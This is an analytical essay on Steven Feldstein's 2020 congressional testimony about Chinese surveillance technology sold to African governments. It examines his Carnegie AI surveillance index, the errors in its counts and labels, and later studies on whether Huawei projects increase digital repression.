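# Steven Feldstein's 2020 testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission

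## The May 2020 hearing and what Feldstein told it

On 8 May 2020 Steven Feldstein testified to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, about the surveillance technology that Chinese companies sell to African governments. Feldstein was a former State Department official and a nonresident fellow of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington research institute. He discussed the technology's role in digital repression, which is a government's use of digital tools such as surveillance, censorship and internet shutdowns to suppress opposition. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Feldstein (2020) argued that Chinese firms and firms from democracies both supplied repressive governments, and that the Chinese systems that had attracted most attention were probably not yet a major tool of repression in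 Africa. His view was more qualified than the common description of China as "exporting digital authoritarianism".

### The Commission and its powers

Congress set up the Commission, a legislative branch body, in October 2000 through a defence authorisation act. Its job is to monitor and report on how trade and economic ties with China affect American national security. According to the Commission's *About Us* page, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate and the Speaker and minority leader of the House each appoint three of its 12 members to renewable two-year terms. A nonpartisan staff does the research. The Commission's work includes Africa because its governing law, reproduced in its *Charter*, requires each annual report to discuss China's growing economic, technological and political relations with other countries and regions.

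The Commission may hold hearings, take testimony and administer oaths, and it may obtain information directly from the Defense Department, the CIA and other federal agencies. The statute does not list a subpoena power. The Commission cannot pass laws or fund programmes. By 1 December each year it must send Congress a report, in classified and unclassified form, with non-binding recommendations for Congress, the President or both.

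A witness files a written statement, speaks briefly, answers the commissioners' questions and may answer more of them in writing afterwards. The Commission publishes all this. Its staff then combine the hearing with their own research, and the commissioners vote on the resulting report. Advice can also reach Congress less visibly, because the Commission briefs congressional offices and gives them confidential help with legislation. In the letter that opens the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2020 Report to Congress* (2020), its chairman and vice chairman counted seven hearings, 62 witnesses and 19 recommendations. All 12 members had voted for the text. Feldstein alone made three proposals, and another witness on his panel made at least half a dozen, so the Commission must leave out much of what witnesses ask for.

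### The hearing and its witnesses

"China's Strategic Aims in Africa" was the fifth hearing of the Commission's 2020 cycle. The commissioners and witnesses met over Webex because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Senate Recording Studio streamed the hearing. The agenda on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Strategic Aims in Africa* (2020) page lists nine witnesses on three panels. The first panel covered the goals of China's Africa policy and the consequences of its influence, the second covered economic activity, and the third covered China's military and security presence.

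Feldstein spoke last on the first panel and covered technology. Before him, David Shinn, a former US ambassador to Burkina Faso and Ethiopia, covered China's overall strategy, and Yun Sun of the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, covered the Chinese Communist Party's ties with African parties and its influence over African media. Each witness had seven minutes. Shinn and Sun had testified to the Commission before, but Vice Chairman Carolyn Bartholomew introduced Feldstein as a newcomer, according to the transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Hearing on China's Strategic Aims in Africa* (2020).

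Feldstein's background was in human rights policy. *Steven Feldstein* (2020), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's short biography for the hearing, lists him as a former deputy assistant secretary in the State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights and Labor, responsible for Africa, international labour affairs and international religious freedom. He held that post from 2014 to 2017, according to a CV on file at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2023). He had also directed the policy office at the US Agency for International Development (USAID) and worked as counsel to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

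In 2017 Feldstein moved to Boise State University in Idaho, where he was an associate professor and held the Frank and Bethine Church Chair of Public Affairs. In 2019 he published an index of AI surveillance around the world at Carnegie, and much of the testimony's data came from it. He was also writing a book on digital repression. In February 2020 he flew to Addis Ababa to interview people for the book, including a former head of the Ethiopian agency that ran most of the state's digital repression.

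### What the Commission already believed

Andreas Borgeas, who chaired the hearing with Carolyn Bartholomew, gave his view before any witness had spoken. In *Opening Statement of Commissioner Andreas Borgeas*, Borgeas (2020) said that Beijing was "contributing to the growth of digitally enabled authoritarianism in Africa" by selling advanced surveillance technologies. His co-chair's view was more mixed. In *Opening Statement of Vice Chairman Carolyn Bartholomew*, Bartholomew (2020) said that China had dominated the building of Africa's telecom infrastructure and complained of debt and opaque project selection, but she also granted that the continent had an immense and unmet need for infrastructure.

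Christopher Maloney, USAID's acting assistant administrator for Africa, did not appear on a panel but submitted a blunter written statement for the hearing record. He wrote that China "views Africa as a proving ground for its model of authoritarian governance", a model he said promotes corruption and a lack of human rights. He added that Chinese infrastructure deals open African markets to companies such as the telecom equipment maker Huawei and create new opportunities for state surveillance.

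The Commission's staff had reached much the same conclusion a week earlier. Green, Nelson and Washington (2020), in the staff research report *China's Engagement with Africa*, treated the continent as the foundation of an "alternative governance regime". Shinn (2020) summarised the report in a blog post, *China-inspired Governance Model for Africa*, which calls Africa a "testing ground" and lists sales of surveillance technology among the means of exporting the model, along with party training and media influence. The report did not bind the Commission, as its front matter makes clear, but the three staff members who wrote it also worked on the hearing. They thanked Shinn and Sun for reviewing early drafts.

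Most of this concerns what Beijing wants, but Feldstein's testimony concerned how African governments use what they buy. Evidence of Beijing's aims does not settle that question, since a supplier may hope to spread its political model to a customer that wants cheap traffic cameras.

### Feldstein's question and his answer

Feldstein began with a few projects: a facial recognition scheme by the Chinese company CloudWalk in Zimbabwe, and Huawei's police surveillance systems in Kenya, Zambia and Uganda. He asked whether the spread of such technology amounted to "reinforcing, if not driving, the spread of digital repression". In his spoken version, he widened this to political repression in general. The claims that technology reinforces repression and that it drives repression need different evidence. Technology reinforces repression if it makes a government better at something it was already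 doing. To show that technology drives repression, one would have to find governments that repress more, or in new ways, because they acquired it.

A "safe city" is a police system that links cameras, sensors and tracking tools to a command centre. Feldstein traced the idea to the "smart city", which development institutions such as the World Bank had promoted as a way for cities to use sensor networks to manage traffic, direct ambulances and save energy. Huawei took the policing part and popularised "safe city" as a marketing term for law enforcement. His example was Nairobi, where Huawei said it had installed 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems, and that a national command centre supported more than 9,000 police officers and 195 police stations. Huawei also credited the system with more efficient policing and higher detention rates. These claims come from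 the system's vendor, and a rise in detentions does not by itself show that crime fell.

Coercive capacity is a state's ability to act on what it learns. Feldstein listed its parts as disciplined security forces, a coherent command structure, and trained people who can analyse information and act on it. To make arrests using a camera network, a government needs people to recognise the face on the screen, work out why the person is of interest, and pass an order to officers who will carry it out.

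Feldstein told the commission that Chinese companies were selling advanced surveillance tools to both autocracies and democracies in Africa, which used them differently. He said the tools reinforced political repression in states with high coercive capacity, such as Egypt, Kenya and Zimbabwe, but were much less useful in weaker states. Chinese firms had no monopoly and often faced stiff competition from companies based in liberal democracies. He called it inconclusive whether the technology gave China access to African data. On whether safe cities were a major tool of digital repression in Africa, he said, "At present, the answer is most likely no." Repression on the continent still relied on people, though he expected the role of surveillance networks to grow.

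### The Digital Silk Road

Surveillance was a small part of a larger trade. The Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme to finance and build infrastructure abroad, began in 2013. Feldstein said about 41 African countries had joined, while Bartholomew said 44. In 2015 Chinese officials began to promote a digital branch, the Digital Silk Road, which covers telecoms, internet connections, cloud computing, artificial intelligence and smart cities. Feldstein called its launch "murky" and warned that firm figures were hard to find. Reports suggested that China had signed Digital Silk Road agreements with at least 16 countries worldwide.

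Feldstein told the commission that, by his own data, Chinese digital activity was under way in at least 47 of Africa's 54 countries. He had compiled the data from a map of Chinese technology companies by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a Canberra research body, and country reports by Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights. The count includes telecom cables, data centres, factories, research laboratories, training courses and university partnerships as well as surveillance, so it shows how widely Chinese technology firms do business but very little about repression. He found that thirteen African countries had acquired advanced surveillance, counting all suppliers.

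For his other measure, money, Feldstein cited a January 2019 Bloomberg article that described $8.43 billion of Digital Silk Road investment in Angola, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe. He had good reason to think this was probably a significant undercount, since it left out documented projects in Kenya, South Africa, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire and Ghana. He also relayed a claim by Chinese officials that the Belt and Road had opened foreign markets to more than 6,000 Chinese internet companies and 10,000 products. That claim is less useful because it covers the whole world and comes from people with an interest in a large number.

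Only two of Bloomberg's five countries, Zambia and Zimbabwe, were also among Feldstein's thirteen. The figures are so incomplete that this comparison is only weak evidence against using Digital Silk Road money as a proxy for surveillance.

Feldstein wrote that African governments were using much of the technology "for benign purposes," such as connecting their citizens and building the digital infrastructure that a modern economy needs. But he added that Chinese exports came with "an authoritarian mindset" that encouraged repressive uses and directly enabled them. The claim that the exports enabled repression is easier to check than the claim about a mindset, because contracts and equipment leave a record.

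During questioning, Chairman Robin Cleveland read aloud from Maloney's statement, which presented American aid as a way to build self-reliance, and asked the panel to compare this with China's approach. Feldstein replied that self-reliance was something of a fallacy in digital technology. He said most African countries could not yet build advanced systems and had to buy them abroad, so the practical question was whether they bought from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, from Europeans or from Americans.

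Later Bartholomew asked what ordinary Africans got out of China's way of doing business. Feldstein said that elites could exploit grand projects, and that a Chinese-built network might contain back doors that let security forces spy on citizens. He added that the same network brought connectivity, cheap phones and mobile payments, and that people might dislike how Chinese firms operated but appreciate getting basic technology that nobody else was offering. He judged the result for the ordinary citizen "a bit of a wash", perhaps with slightly more benefit than harm.

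### What the Commission passed on

The Commission sent its report to Congress on 1 December 2020. The Africa chapter, *China's Strategic Aims in Africa* (2020), drew on the hearing and on a staff interview with Feldstein three weeks before it. Under the heading "Beijing Exports Techno-Authoritarianism", the commissioners cited his finding that Chinese companies supplied advanced surveillance technology to twelve African countries, listed his nine safe-city countries in a footnote, and quoted his charge that Chinese firms were "directly propping up an oppressive government" in Zimbabwe. They also acknowledged that smart-city technology has legitimate uses and reported the worries about data privacy that he had described in African democracies.

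That passage left out Feldstein's main caveats: he thought safe cities were most likely not a major tool of repression, and companies from democracies competed for the same business. The sentence about "digitally enabled authoritarianism" from Borgeas's opening statement, however, reappeared almost word for word. The chapter's one recommendation was for a report on whether China was using the African Growth and Opportunity Act, which gives eligible African countries tariff-free access to the American market, to get around US trade policy.

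## The Carnegie surveillance index and the count of thirteen African countries

Feldstein wrote in the first note to his testimony that much of its data came from two of his own 2019 publications: a January article in the *Journal of Democracy* and a September working paper for Carnegie. The article explained why autocrats would want AI surveillance and described its use in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. His African numbers came from the index in the working paper.

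### Why autocrats would want it

In *The Road to Digital Unfreedom*, Feldstein (2019) began with two problems for rulers who govern by force. Police and soldiers are expensive, and the more a ruler depends on them, the more easily they can overthrow him. Software that scans messages and camera feeds needs fewer people, so it costs less and reduces the danger of mutiny. It may even work without violence, since people who think software is scanning their messages have a reason to keep quiet.

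He added that coups accounted for 48.6% of autocrats' exits from power between 1946 and 1988 but only 13% between 1989 and 2017, when popular revolts and election defeats became the most common causes. Modern autocrats therefore have more reason to monitor the public than the military.

Feldstein's main case was Xinjiang, where Chinese authorities had put an estimated one million or more people, mostly Uyghurs, in camps. A policing program combined camera footage, phone identifiers, checkpoint scans, and health and bank records to flag people as threats, and security forces could then detain them indefinitely. But Xinjiang fits poorly with the argument that AI saves money and manpower. Its reported budget for security projects rose from $27 million in all of 2015 to more than $1 billion in the first three months of 2017, and tens of thousands of agents staffed police stations a few hundred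 feet apart. Feldstein thought a comparable system without AI would have cost far more, though he gave no estimate. In 2020, he cited the article to say that technology in Xinjiang had reinforced "a massive police presence" and that China's actions were, for now, unique.

His view of China's motives also changed during 2019. In January he called the spread of AI to authoritarian governments "a key component of Chinese geopolitical strategy". By April, in *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy*, Feldstein (2019) reported that, on an interim count, Chinese AI surveillance exports were going to at least 54 of 90 countries, and he judged that China mainly wanted to dominate the market and make money. In September he wrote that it was still perplexing how far Chinese companies acted for the state rather than for themselves.

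### How the index worked

For the September paper, *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance*, Feldstein (2019) examined 176 countries to find out which governments used AI surveillance, what kinds they used and who supplied it. He counted three kinds: smart or safe city platforms, facial recognition, and smart policing (software that sifts large amounts of data to find suspects or predict crimes). He left out technologies such as cloud computing that surveillance systems need but have many other uses.

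One full-time researcher, with volunteer help, searched country by country through news reports, company documents, academic articles and other public material, mostly from 2017 to 2019. Feldstein sorted the sources into three tiers, from most to least reliable: major outlets such as the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times*, major national media, and blog posts and other weakly supported web pages. He used third-tier sources only when several other sources agreed. He excluded Angola, Tunisia and several other countries because the evidence for them was only circumstantial or anecdotal.

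Each entry in the index was a yes or a no, so a country with a few dozen facial recognition cameras in one city would get the same mark as one with a nationwide network. Feldstein chose not to score intensity because he thought too little was known to do so without introducing the researcher's own bias. He also did not separate lawful from unlawful surveillance. A mark in the index is evidence that a government has a system, but it does not measure how well the system works or whether the police abuse it.

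Feldstein found AI surveillance in at least 75 of the 176 countries. Facial recognition was the most common kind, used in 64 countries, followed by smart or safe city systems in 56 and smart policing in 52. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries, and Huawei alone supplied at least 50. American companies supplied 32, led by IBM with 11. Japan's NEC, the largest supplier from outside China, supplied 14.

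AI surveillance was most common in advanced democracies, 51% of which used it. The share was 37% among closed autocracies, the least democratic of Feldstein's four classes, and 41% in each of the two classes between them. Part of this gap may come from the method, since journalists and city councils in democracies publish information about surveillance that autocracies keep secret, and Feldstein warned that governments conceal their surveillance. He also argued that the quality of a country's governance was the most important factor in whether it would use the technology for repression. This is plausible, but he could not test it with the index, which does not measure repression.

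His evidence of rapid growth has a similar problem. Freedom House had reported Chinese AI surveillance in 18 of 65 countries in 2018, and a year later Feldstein found it in 47 of the same 65. Two teams that searched in different ways could have reached different totals even if companies had sold no new surveillance systems in between.

### From fifteen African countries to thirteen

The 2019 index included fifteen African countries. Feldstein told the Commission that he had extrapolated from this data and updated it, and he arrived at thirteen countries. Nine of them were building safe cities: Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, South Africa, Uganda and Zambia. Chinese firms were developing the safe cities in all nine and supplied advanced surveillance of some kind to all thirteen countries except Namibia.

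| Country | Regime type, 2019 index | Regime type, 2020 testimony | Safe city, 2020 testimony | Companies, 2019 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algeria | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy | No | BAE, Huawei |
| Botswana | Electoral democracy | Liberal democracy | Yes | Huawei |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | Yes | Huawei |
| Egypt | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy | No | Honeywell, Huawei |
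| Ghana | Electoral democracy | Liberal democracy | Yes | Huawei |
| Kenya | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy | Yes | Huawei, NEC, Safaricom |
| Mauritius | Liberal democracy | Electoral democracy | Yes | Huawei |
| Morocco | Electoral democracy | Closed autocracy | Yes | BAE, Huawei |
| Namibia | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | No | Otesa |
| Nigeria | Electoral autocracy | Not listed | Not listed | Huawei |
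| Rwanda | Electoral autocracy | Not listed | Not listed | Huawei |
| South Africa | Electoral democracy | Electoral democracy | Yes | Huawei |
| Uganda | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy | Yes | Huawei |
| Zambia | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy | Yes | Hikvision, Huawei, ZTE |
| Zimbabwe | Electoral autocracy | Electoral democracy | No | CloudWalk, Hikvision, Huawei |

In the testimony's table, Kenya's row, for example, has marks for all four technologies that Feldstein counted in 2020: safe cities, facial recognition, smart policing and social media monitoring. Kenya also has marks for Chinese suppliers and for membership of the Belt and Road Initiative, but not for the Digital Silk Road. The rest of the row gives internet access at 18% of the population and a world rank of 69th for military spending. It also includes two rankings from a separate source, the Digital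 Society Project, which place Kenya 38th in Africa for social media surveillance and 40th for online censorship, where first means the most.

Kenya had all four technologies but ranked well down the African list for social media surveillance. Morocco and South Africa, the other two countries with all four, ranked 40th and 42nd. Algeria had only smart policing and ranked fourth, while Zimbabwe had two technologies and ranked second. Social media surveillance is only one kind of surveillance, but these rankings are a good reason not to treat the number of technologies a country has as a measure of how closely its government watches its citizens.

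Feldstein did not explain why he no longer counted Nigeria and Rwanda. He may have decided that the evidence for them was too weak, but the index had included both eight months earlier, with Huawei as the named supplier. He told the Commission that his 2019 report had covered four kinds of surveillance, but it had covered only three. The addition was social media monitoring. This cannot explain the omissions, because a wider definition should not lower a count. It also added no countries, because each of the thirteen had at least one of the original three technologies.

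The regime types in Feldstein's table contain a plainer mistake. In the text of the testimony, he described Algeria, Egypt, Zambia and Zimbabwe as competitive authoritarian states, which hold elections on terms that heavily favour the government, but the table lists all four as electoral democracies. The 2019 index classed them as electoral autocracies, which the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* page defines as countries with an average score between 2.5 and 4.9 on three democracy ratings. The 2020 table has no electoral autocracies. It lists all six of its countries that were in that class in 2019, including Kenya and Uganda, as electoral democracies.

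This was probably a labelling mistake. Anyone relying on the table would count twelve democracies and one autocracy, Morocco. Correcting the six labels gives six democracies and seven autocracies, which still supports Feldstein's claim that a diverse group of countries buys this technology.

The count of nine safe cities may be too low, so it is safer to read it as a minimum. Feldstein told the Commission that Huawei staff had encouraged Ugandan security officials to visit Algiers and study the company's "intelligent video surveillance system" there, yet Algeria has no safe-city mark. The Algiers cameras may have lacked a feature he required, such as a command centre, but he gave no test that would exclude them.

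Feldstein also suggested that fairly high military spending was something the thirteen countries shared, and said that Algeria, Egypt and South Africa were in the world's top 50. His table puts Egypt 51st and Morocco, which he did not mention, 47th. The median country of the thirteen ranks 86th. The link between military spending and AI surveillance was much stronger worldwide, since forty of the fifty biggest military spenders had AI surveillance in 2019.

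Feldstein argued that Chinese firms faced stiff competition from firms in democracies. The 2019 index lists both kinds of supplier in four of the thirteen countries: Algeria and Morocco had also bought from Britain's BAE, Egypt from the American company Honeywell, and Kenya from NEC. For the other eight countries with Chinese suppliers, it names only Chinese companies. The index does not record losing bids, so there may have been more competition than this suggests. Still, Feldstein's main example of Western competition was spyware in Ethiopia, which is not one of the thirteen countries.

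### IPVM's criticism and Feldstein's reply

IPVM, a publication on the video surveillance industry, checked the index's sources and found errors in both directions. According to IPVM's *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, Feldstein had counted ordinary video cameras as AI. Two of his sources, on China and South Korea, were 2009 case studies of simple cameras made by Axis. A Canadian source was about shopping malls testing facial recognition without government involvement.

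IPVM also thought Feldstein had missed much of the market. The Chinese company Hikvision had made AI a standard part of its products and was selling them in virtually every country. It had taken an AI roadshow to ten South African cities, yet the index names only Huawei in South Africa. IPVM considered the lists of key companies especially unreliable, and argued that Huawei and IBM ranked so high partly because they had documented their city projects better than others.

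Feldstein accepted several of these points. He removed the shopping-mall source and said he had updated the index to address the Axis material. On the missing sales, he replied that he was interested in government use at scale. He saw little significance in a police department with several standalone cameras, but a great deal in 1,000 facial recognition cameras linked to a security centre in a capital city. This distinction is sensible, but the index cannot show it because it records only yes or no.

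None of IPVM's examples of a wrongly counted system came from Africa, but its point about publicity matters there because Huawei appears in fourteen of the fifteen African entries. Some of that lead is surely real, but some may reflect how readily Huawei advertises its police projects.

### Later editions and newer research

*AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)* (Feldstein, 2022) raised the total to 97 of 179 countries. Facial recognition had reached 78 countries, smart policing 69, smart or safe cities 64, and social media surveillance, now a formal category, 38. The new edition drew on sources from as far back as 2012, and Feldstein had said in 2019 that it was nearly impossible to determine which systems were in use in a given year. Some of the increase may therefore come from older systems that he had not found before, and some of the systems he counted may no longer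 have been running.

His 2021 book, *The Rise of Digital Repression*, and its accompanying Digital Repression Index covered what governments do, which the surveillance index had left out. The two measures can diverge. In the appendix to the June 2022 report *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance*, where higher scores mean more repression, Feldstein gave Kenya 0.00 and South Africa −0.59. Gabon scored 0.76 and Togo 0.54, though neither had been among his thirteen countries with advanced surveillance.

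The same report focused on 67 "swing states", his term for weak democracies and governments that mix democratic and autocratic features. He found AI surveillance in 44 of them. Nigeria, missing from the 2020 testimony, was one of three countries he singled out for surveillance practices that raised concerns about privacy, fairness or the rule of law. He had also become more interested in whether the systems worked. For example, Lahore in Pakistan installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, but total crime in the surrounding province of Punjab rose or stayed flat over the next several years.

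The newest comparable figure for Africa is eleven countries, from *Smart city surveillance in Africa* (2026). Researchers at Britain's Institute of Development Studies and their partners studied surveillance of public spaces in Algeria, Egypt, Kenya, Mauritius, Mozambique, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Uganda, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Feldstein's fellow panellist Shinn noted in *Chinese Artificial Intelligence Surveillance in 11 African Countries* (2026) that China supplied all eleven. Their governments had spent more than $2 billion in total on Chinese-built systems, according to *African Governments are Using "Smart City" Systems to Monitor Dissent*, a CIVICUS interview with the study's co-editor Wairagala Wakabi.

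The institute chose its eleven countries and did not survey the whole continent, so its lower count does not show a decline from Feldstein's thirteen. Seven of the eleven were on Feldstein's 2020 list, Nigeria and Rwanda were on his 2019 list, and Mozambique and Senegal were on neither. Feldstein's 2020 list and the institute's 2026 list together cover seventeen African countries. The institute's eleven include Algeria, Egypt and Zimbabwe, three of the four countries that Feldstein counted in 2020 as having advanced surveillance but no safe city.

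## Whether Chinese technology drives repression in Africa

In 2020 Feldstein had little statistical evidence on whether surveillance systems made African governments more repressive, so he argued mostly from individual cases. Researchers have since found that Huawei's technology increases digital repression in autocracies. The largest long-run effect they measured was on internet shutdowns, which do not require cameras.

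### Coercive capacity and type of government

Feldstein first argued that surveillance technology does more for governments with high coercive capacity than for weak ones. He thought the stable democracies of Botswana, Ghana, Mauritius and South Africa had less interest in repression and bought the technology mainly for other purposes, such as dealing with crime in South African cities. Chinese products were cheap, and Chinese firms marketed them in places where many American and European firms had no presence. His contacts praised the prices but wondered whether the Chinese government would see their data.

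The most direct test of whether the type of government matters is *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (2025), by the political scientists Carter and Carter. They used records of 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. For each country that received a project above a certain size, they used data from countries without one to estimate how much digital repression it would have had without Huawei. They then compared this estimate with the country's actual score from V-Dem, a research project in which experts rate political conditions in each country.

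The table gives the average effects of projects worth at least $1 million, close to the median size. A positive number means more repression, and the number in brackets is the standard error. An estimate less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Type of digital repression | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking websites | 0.399 (0.093) | 0.077 (0.052) |
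| Internet shutdowns | 0.433 (0.102) | −0.125 (0.135) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.395 (0.165) | 0.203 (0.135) |
| Arrests for online content | 0.207 (0.077) | −0.180 (0.176) |

Carter and Carter estimate that the effects on blocking, shutdowns and monitoring in autocracies were 20% to 25% of the gap between the average autocracy and the average democracy, and that the effect on arrests was about 10%. Ten years after a project began, the effect on shutdowns had grown to about 35%.

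They concluded that Huawei had no clear or consistent effect in democracies. This is convincing for shutdowns and arrests, where the estimates for democracies are negative, but less so for social media monitoring, where the estimate is half as large as in autocracies and too uncertain to rule out a real increase. When they included projects as small as $250,000, website blocking in democracies also rose by half as much as in autocracies, an increase unlikely to be due to chance.

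The result could be biased if experts who see Chinese companies arrive assume that repression has risen. Carter and Carter ran the same test on Chinese aid, weapons and official finance and found no similar effect. The general growth of internet and phone connections had no effect either, so the effect seems specific to Huawei. But they could not separate the effect of safe cities from that of phone networks, because Huawei keeps its contracts secret.

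*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter 2022), an earlier version of the study that covered only Africa, found that 81% of Huawei's transfers to the continent went to autocracies. Many kinds of African government buy Chinese technology, as Feldstein says, but Huawei's transfers go mostly to autocracies.

Neither version tests coercive capacity, since an autocracy can have weak police. Feldstein offered no measure of it and named no low-capacity country, so his claim about weak states is plausible but hard to check. One good objection is that a weak state may be able to get the skills it lacks from others. Carter and Carter suggest that this may be why Huawei sends staff to help its customers. AI may also let a weak state manage with fewer trained people, as Feldstein argued in 2019 and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues again. The state would still need officers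 willing to make the arrests.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, compiled 1,636 surveillance AI deals from 2008 to 2021, starting from the sources for Feldstein's 2019 index. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of political unrest, while mature democracies were not. Purchases by autocracies and weak democracies had not been rising before the unrest.

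This fits the idea that technology reinforces repression better than the idea that it drives repression, because the governments already had opponents they wanted to control. Political institutions also got worse around the time of these purchases, but that does not show that the technology was to blame, since a government that is cracking down may both weaken its institutions and buy cameras. Still, Carter and Carter found an effect after accounting for protests and coup attempts. The most likely reading of the two studies is that governments already inclined to repress buy the technology and then repress more than they would have without it.

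### Other suppliers and the "authoritarian mindset"

Feldstein's second claim was that China is not the only seller, and his main evidence came from Ethiopia. ZTE had built most of the national telecom network, and its chief executive boasted that no other country had bought such a network from a single equipment supplier. Feldstein thought this role had let China shape the government's choices and give it the means for surveillance and censorship. But he thought it inaccurate to hold China responsible for Ethiopia's digital repression. The Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware, had documented sales to the government by Israeli, Italian and German firms.

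In Addis Ababa, Feldstein asked Tekleberhan Woldearegay, the former director of Ethiopia's Information Network Security Agency, about Chinese influence. Tekleberhan replied that "always the Americans think we're working behind the door with the Chinese" and called this completely false. He said his agency had looked for the best technology anywhere and had bought from Israel, Italy, Germany, America and China.

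Tekleberhan had reason to present his old agency's purchases as ordinary national security and to deny that a foreign power had guided them. His list of suppliers is more credible than his denial, because the Citizen Lab had independently documented the Israeli, Italian and German sales, but its spyware research could not show whether Chinese officials had advised his agency in private. The evidence about American suppliers is thinner. In his written statement, Feldstein credits the Citizen Lab with findings about only the other three countries, though he added American firms when he spoke.

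Ethiopia is also an odd example of the "stiff competition" that Feldstein said Chinese firms faced. Its government bought both spyware for a few phones and a national network, but companies that sell such spyware do not compete with companies that build networks. Chinese firms faced even less competition in Zimbabwe, where American sanctions made it risky for Western companies to sell sensitive equipment to the government. Feldstein said Chinese companies had eagerly filled the gap.

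Worldwide, his claim holds up well. China was the largest exporter in Beraja and colleagues' data, but its 250 deals were only about 15% of the total, and American companies had 215. The average autocracy or weak democracy had made 8.5 deals, 2.2 of them with Chinese companies. These are rough measures of influence, because a small private contract counts as much as a national system.

Feldstein's statement that Chinese exports come with an authoritarian mindset is harder to reconcile with this. If Italian spyware and a Chinese network both helped Ethiopia's government, the seller's political values do not explain much. There is some evidence that China is different. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies, while American exports did not. But Carter and Carter found no preference for autocracies in Huawei's wider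 business after accounting for population, income, earlier Chinese aid and other factors.

Demand from the buyers may explain part of the tilt. Shortly before the hearing, Greitens (2020) argued in *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* that conditions in the buying countries made Chinese technology attractive despite worries about security and privacy. The Chinese state also encourages the trade. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, treats smart-city technology as part of China's security diplomacy on the continent. But a government can promote exports for money or influence without wanting to spread its political system.

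Huawei's equipment is a simpler explanation than a mindset, because built-in censorship tools make repression easier whatever the network's builders believe. According to Carter and Carter, Huawei's telecom networks generally include devices that inspect internet traffic and can block websites. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, and in at least 18 of them the devices had been used for censorship.

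### Access to African data

Feldstein's third claim was that the evidence on Chinese access to African data was inconclusive. His main example was CloudWalk's agreement with Zimbabwe. Researchers at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute had written that, in return for CloudWalk's technology, Zimbabwe would send biometric data on millions of its citizens to China, where the data would help develop facial recognition that works on more ethnic groups. Feldstein thought this might be true but knew of few other examples.

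At the hearing, Commissioner Michael Wessel asked Feldstein whether Huawei, ZTE and other Chinese companies were gaining access to data through their work in Africa. Feldstein said he had heard many rumours but had found nothing definitive. He guessed that most African countries had no laws to protect the data, and suggested that the United States could help build that protection.

Yun Sun then raised the case of the African Union's computer system, which Feldstein had not mentioned. The Chinese government had provided the system as part of an aid package for the African Union's complex in Addis Ababa, with Huawei as the main contractor. Sun said there were investigations in 2018 and 2019 into the transfer of African Union data to Shanghai. African Union officials refused to comment, but Sun had looked into the Chinese explanation during research in China. She was told that the data needed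 regular backups and that the backup server was in Shanghai. Bartholomew called this "a very interesting explanation", according to the commission's transcript.

If Sun's account is right, the Chinese side accepted that the data had gone to Shanghai and disputed only the reason. That is stronger evidence than the rumours Feldstein had heard. However, it concerns an office computer system that China gave to an international organisation, and Feldstein was discussing surveillance equipment that companies sell to governments. "Inconclusive" was still a fair word for the general question.

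The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission returned to Chinese data collection in April 2026. In the transcript, *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026), the consultant Nigel Cory said Chinese law gives the state access to data that Chinese companies hold, and no independent courts limit that access. But when Commissioner Jonathan Stivers asked how well the system works, Cory said outsiders had only anecdotal evidence of what happens in practice.

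Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University went further and said that China siphons off data as it passes through Chinese telecom infrastructure around the world. If so, Africa's reliance on Huawei and ZTE would be a serious weakness. But Lohn was speaking generally, and Cory's regional example was Southeast Asia. Their testimony is better evidence that Beijing could obtain African data than that it has.

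### Safe cities, shutdowns and spyware

Feldstein's fourth claim was that safe cities were most likely not yet a major tool of repression in Africa. He called them "boutique surveillance techniques" that most governments lacked the money and institutions to use reliably. Governments had blunter methods, such as arresting journalists and activists, which took very little technology. They could also shut down the internet with immediate results, though he thought shutdowns failed to suppress dissent for long, as leaders in Sudan and Ethiopia had found. When governments did spy on people, they mostly put spyware on the devices of individual targets.

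His best-known example of abuse fits this description. In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents by intercepting their messages and tracking their phones. Huawei denied the allegations. One target in Uganda was Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. According to Carter and Carter, Ugandan police installed spyware on his phone and then asked Huawei engineers, who shared an office with them, for help using it. Carter and Carter also say that engineers in Zambia helped the government break into the communications of bloggers who ran a pro-opposition news site, and that police tracked and arrested the bloggers.

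Feldstein's written testimony describes intercepted messages and phone tracking. But when Commissioner Bob Borochoff asked about facial recognition, Feldstein said the *Journal* story was about Huawei providing that technology to Museveni for use against his opponents. He may have been thinking of the $126 million facial recognition system that Uganda later agreed to buy from Huawei. The slip matters because reading one politician's messages is the targeted spying that Feldstein considered typical of Africa, while using a network of cameras to find opponents would have been evidence against his claim.

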